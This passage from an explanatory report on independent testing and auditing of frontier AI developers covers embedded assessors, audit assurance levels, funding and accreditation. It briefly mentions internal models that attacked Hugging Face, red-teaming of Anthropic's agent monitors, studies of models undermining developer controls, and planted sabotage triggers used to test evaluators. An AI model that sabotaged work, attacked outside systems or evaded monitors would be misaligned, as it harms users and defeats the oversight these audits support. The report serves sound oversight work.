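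Formal approval may therefore be more useful for AI than it was for the internet, because governments and large customers can require an approved standard. But existing partnerships don't include enough of the organisations that know how to test frontier models. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, another consortium, have official links to ISO/IEC's AI committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found that relations with the AI safety institutes appeared weak.

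If the institutes did join, ISO's members could approve the rules for revising the test, since voting on every new hacking task would make little sense. The rules would cover who may change the test, how outsiders can object, how laboratories compare editions and how quickly an old edition expires. A specialist body could then publish new tasks within weeks, and a developer or civil society group would have somewhere to complain if it thought that body had broken the rules.

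## Who has the access, skill and independence to test a frontier model?

A phone manufacturer can send a sample to any of hundreds of laboratories, which need little more than the phone and the test specification. Testing a frontier model thoroughly may require unreleased versions, training records and conversations with the staff who built it, all of which the developer controls.

Four kinds of tester could do the work, and none is strong on every count:

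| | Commercial laboratories and certifiers | Government AI safety institutes | Specialist non-profits | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models and records | Whatever the client provides | Some models, by agreement | Some models and, recently, some internal systems | Complete |
| Skill in frontier testing | Mostly unproven | High in the best institutes | High, but few staff | High |
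| Classified or dangerous knowledge | Used to trade secrets, less so to weapons science | Best placed | Often need outside specialists | Uneven, and little that is classified |
| Who pays | Usually the tested company | Taxpayers | Mostly donors, sometimes developers | The developer |
| Power to publish a bad result | Usually up to the client | Depends on agreements and on the government | Considerable, but subject to redactions | Their own choice, within disclosure laws |

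Developers know their own models best, but a bad result may delay a release and cost them money. This can bias even honest testers. A team with a deadline may stop looking for better prompts once the model has scored below the threshold. OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly to protect against "self-confirmation".

Commercial laboratories and certifiers are good at keeping records and protecting clients' secrets. But accreditation to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show that a certifier can elicit a model's hacking skills. These firms may soon have more frontier work anyway. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law every year. A certifier could check much of this compliance from documents, but would need other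 skills to judge whether the developer's tests were any good.

Governments have an advantage in testing models for weapons risks. Someone testing whether a model can help design a nuclear device has to know which answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts, or adapt quickly enough to new models. Developers can also withhold new models from government testers, as two reportedly did with the UK institute. And a government may have reasons to keep a result quiet, especially if it is promoting the company that built the model.

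Specialist evaluators have the best recent record of publishing awkward findings, though their small size is their main weakness. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its model development. The assessment prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

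### From customer access to a desk inside the company

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They could send a model prompts and read its answers, but couldn't see how the developer had trained it or was using it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face attack, and can't show whether the developer's monitors cover all internal use of the model.

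An "embedded" assessor usually works in the developer's offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. METR did this first, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities nobody had known about, which suggests that an outsider could find things the company's own staff had missed.

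METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access".

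### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It gave few other details.

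The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

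Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company is entitled to discipline staff who leak secrets, and an evaluator doesn't need every secret. But OpenAI wrote the confidentiality rules, employed the people who might have useful information for METR, and decided whether they had broken the rules. Even if it applied those rules fairly, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. Laboratories that test phones rarely face this problem because they can measure transmit power without interviewing the manufacturer's engineers.

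### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

Five weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and publication.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce describes the terms of its access to OpenAI's models. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-like access.

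Apollo has a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

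If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for embedded assessment, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

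Some of these restrictions are reasonable. An evaluator shouldn't publish trade secrets or a security hole that the company hasn't had time to close. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has asked for time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. A fixed deadline would keep this delay from becoming permanent.

The most worrying restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal at the time. Transluce can send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so bad news should at least reach someone senior, but the public might not hear it.

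Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. The assessors can also disclose many of the restrictions they work under, while customers usually learn less about the terms of a commercial test.

Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms. Evaluators would get anything they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, and they would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redacted material affected their conclusions.

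### When developers want outside help

The Frontier Model Forum sees three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's work, testing the model with their own methods, and supplying skills and staff the developer lacks. The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous-capability threshold, when the protections are new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For models far from a threshold, a limited check of the developer's work may be enough.

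This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, and the Forum is right that few organisations can do the job. But developers usually rely on their own tests to decide whether a model is near a threshold. If weak elicitation makes a model look harmless, it also makes outside testing seem less necessary. A few random checks of supposedly low-risk models would help catch this mistake.

The Forum is also an association of the developers that outsiders would be checking. It says outside assessments complement internal ones "where appropriate" and leaves their timing and depth to the developer. It doesn't propose letting assessors insist on access or delay a release.

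### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding system, "frontier AI auditing", in January 2026. Outside experts with access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

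The proposal has dozens of co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the work well, but they also stand to gain if more audits are done.

They want every audit to state one of four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the conclusions. The cost estimates are very uncertain:

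| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible already |
| 2: moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, internal records, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
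| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety-related internal messages | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

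When assessing the risk of cyberattacks, a level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of attack. A level 2 auditor would rerun the developer's own tests and check that the company followed its release rules and that customers are getting the model the auditor tested. A level 3 auditor could confirm that the developer had no large training runs it hadn't disclosed. A level 4 audit is meant to be reliable even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor, and could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

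The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It acknowledges that a level 1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields.

By December 2026, level 2 looked achievable but not routine. Apollo's project at OpenAI has roughly the right length and gives its team some training data and monitoring records. But each of OpenAI's pilots concentrates on a few subjects, while level 2 also requires records of computing power and governance decisions, as well as interviews across the company. Level 3 is further off because it requires that auditors can read internal messages and choose whom to interview.

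#### Why a good model test isn't enough

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a test can be right about one model and still give the wrong impression of the developer. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the well-known public model while a riskier version runs inside the company or at a special customer.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the result no longer describes what people are using.
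- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that splits the same job into small steps.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can steal the model from a poorly protected internal system and run it without any safeguards.

Auditors would examine a developer's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions, all together. Hardware matters because a training run leaves traces in chip use. If a developer can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may have poor records or an undisclosed model.

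Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, a frontier auditor could run new tests and choose the criteria. But two auditors with this much freedom may reach different conclusions about the same company, and a reader would struggle to tell whether a conclusion was due to the company or the auditor. The proposal tries to limit this problem with a standard process and report format.

#### What the proposal takes from certification

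The proposal has much in common with telecom certification, including independent assessors, accreditation, a defined scope, subcontractors for specialised work and repeated checks after the first assessment. The idea of different levels of confidence comes from financial auditing, where a "limited" review provides less assurance than a full audit.

The biggest departure from phone testing is that the auditor has no fixed test specification and may follow up anything suspicious, as a security tester would. The auditor reports a judgement with a stated level of confidence rather than a pass or a fail. A phone laboratory that receives no sample has nothing to report, but an auditor who is refused access without a good reason should count the refusal against the company, a practice that also comes from financial auditing.

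Keeping both the model and the test questions secret is another technical obstacle. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps both secret by running the test in a sealed part of a computer chip, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### Who should pay?

Telecom manufacturers normally pay for their own tests, and the forged and copied reports in Korea and the United States show that this arrangement can fail badly. Frontier AI evaluators would also depend more heavily on each client, because there are so few developers. An evaluator that audited five developers for $1 million each would lose a fifth of its income if one left, whereas a radio laboratory with 300 clients paying equal fees would lose a third of one percent.

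Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors that depend on a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent accounting scandals. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

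There are three main ways to weaken the link between payment and result:

**Assigned auditors.** The developer still pays, but a regulator picks the auditor from an approved list, so a lenient auditor can't expect the developer to reward it with more work. The regulator needs legal authority to assign auditors and a long enough list to choose from. If only three organisations could audit a frontier developer, and two had recently worked for it, the regulator would have only one without recent ties to the developer.

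Under a pooled-fee system, all frontier developers would pay into a fund that hires the auditors. Five level 3 audits at $4 million each would cost $20 million a year, which is small compared with what these companies spend on computing. The developers shouldn't run the fund, since they might agree to keep audits short.

Taxpayers already pay for the government institutes and could pay private auditors too. Public funding removes the commercial pressure but leaves testing exposed to budget cuts and to suspicions of political bias, like those about the Korean institute's unpublished scores.

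Pooled fees, with the regulator assigning the auditor, look like the best of these options for routine audits. Anything classified would still require a government institute.

These remedies would have changed little about Transluce's pilot, because Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI provides the computing power and decides whether to grant more access, and the two have yet to settle the details of a larger assessment planned for 2027, so Transluce still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, may have been tempted by the prospect of a sale. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

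A legal right of access would do more for an unpaid evaluator's independence than new funding would. Charnock and colleagues point out that onsite inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production, and that American law provides for it in all three. A bank therefore can't cancel its next inspection over an unfavorable report.

### What could accreditation certify?

Accreditors rely on technical experts to judge a laboratory's work. For radio tests, they can find plenty who don't work for the laboratory or its clients. In frontier AI, most people qualified to judge a difficult evaluation work for a developer, a government institute or one of a few evaluators. An accreditor might have to ask one evaluator to assess a competitor, or a developer's employee to assess an evaluator that will later test that developer.

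Accreditation could still cover much that doesn't require rare expertise, such as who funds an evaluator, how it protects dangerous material, and whether it kept records of failed attempts as well as successful ones. Transluce plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that METR helped write. An ordinary auditor could verify much of that document by reading the contract.

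Skill is harder to certify, but an accreditor could measure some of it without being able to do the work itself. It could hide flaws in openly available models and see how many the evaluator finds. For example, one model might sabotage a program whenever the user mentions a particular company. The accreditor should also include some models without planted flaws, to check how often the evaluator raises false alarms.

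The number of hidden flaws matters. An evaluator that finds only 55% of such flaws in the long run still has about a 5% chance of finding all five in a small exam:

0.55^5 ≈ 0.05

With 20 flaws, an evaluator would need a long-run success rate of about 86% to have the same chance of a perfect score. Even then, planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise during training, and success with an older model doesn't guarantee success with a more capable one.

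Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. These endorsements would be more informative than a general certificate for "AI testing", because an excellent cyber evaluator may know little about virology.

They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. Unlike an accreditor that visits every couple of years, it could examine individual audits and compare different firms' reports.

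An accreditation body would need staff skilled enough to challenge the auditors' findings, and would have to recruit them from the same small group as everyone else. It could start by rerunning a few of the most important tests each year and publishing how often it got the same result. Until it has that experience, accreditation should be provisional, expire after about a year and name the exact kinds of test it covers. If governments made full accreditation compulsory too early, they would probably have to choose between approving weak auditors and leaving the market to two or three organisations.
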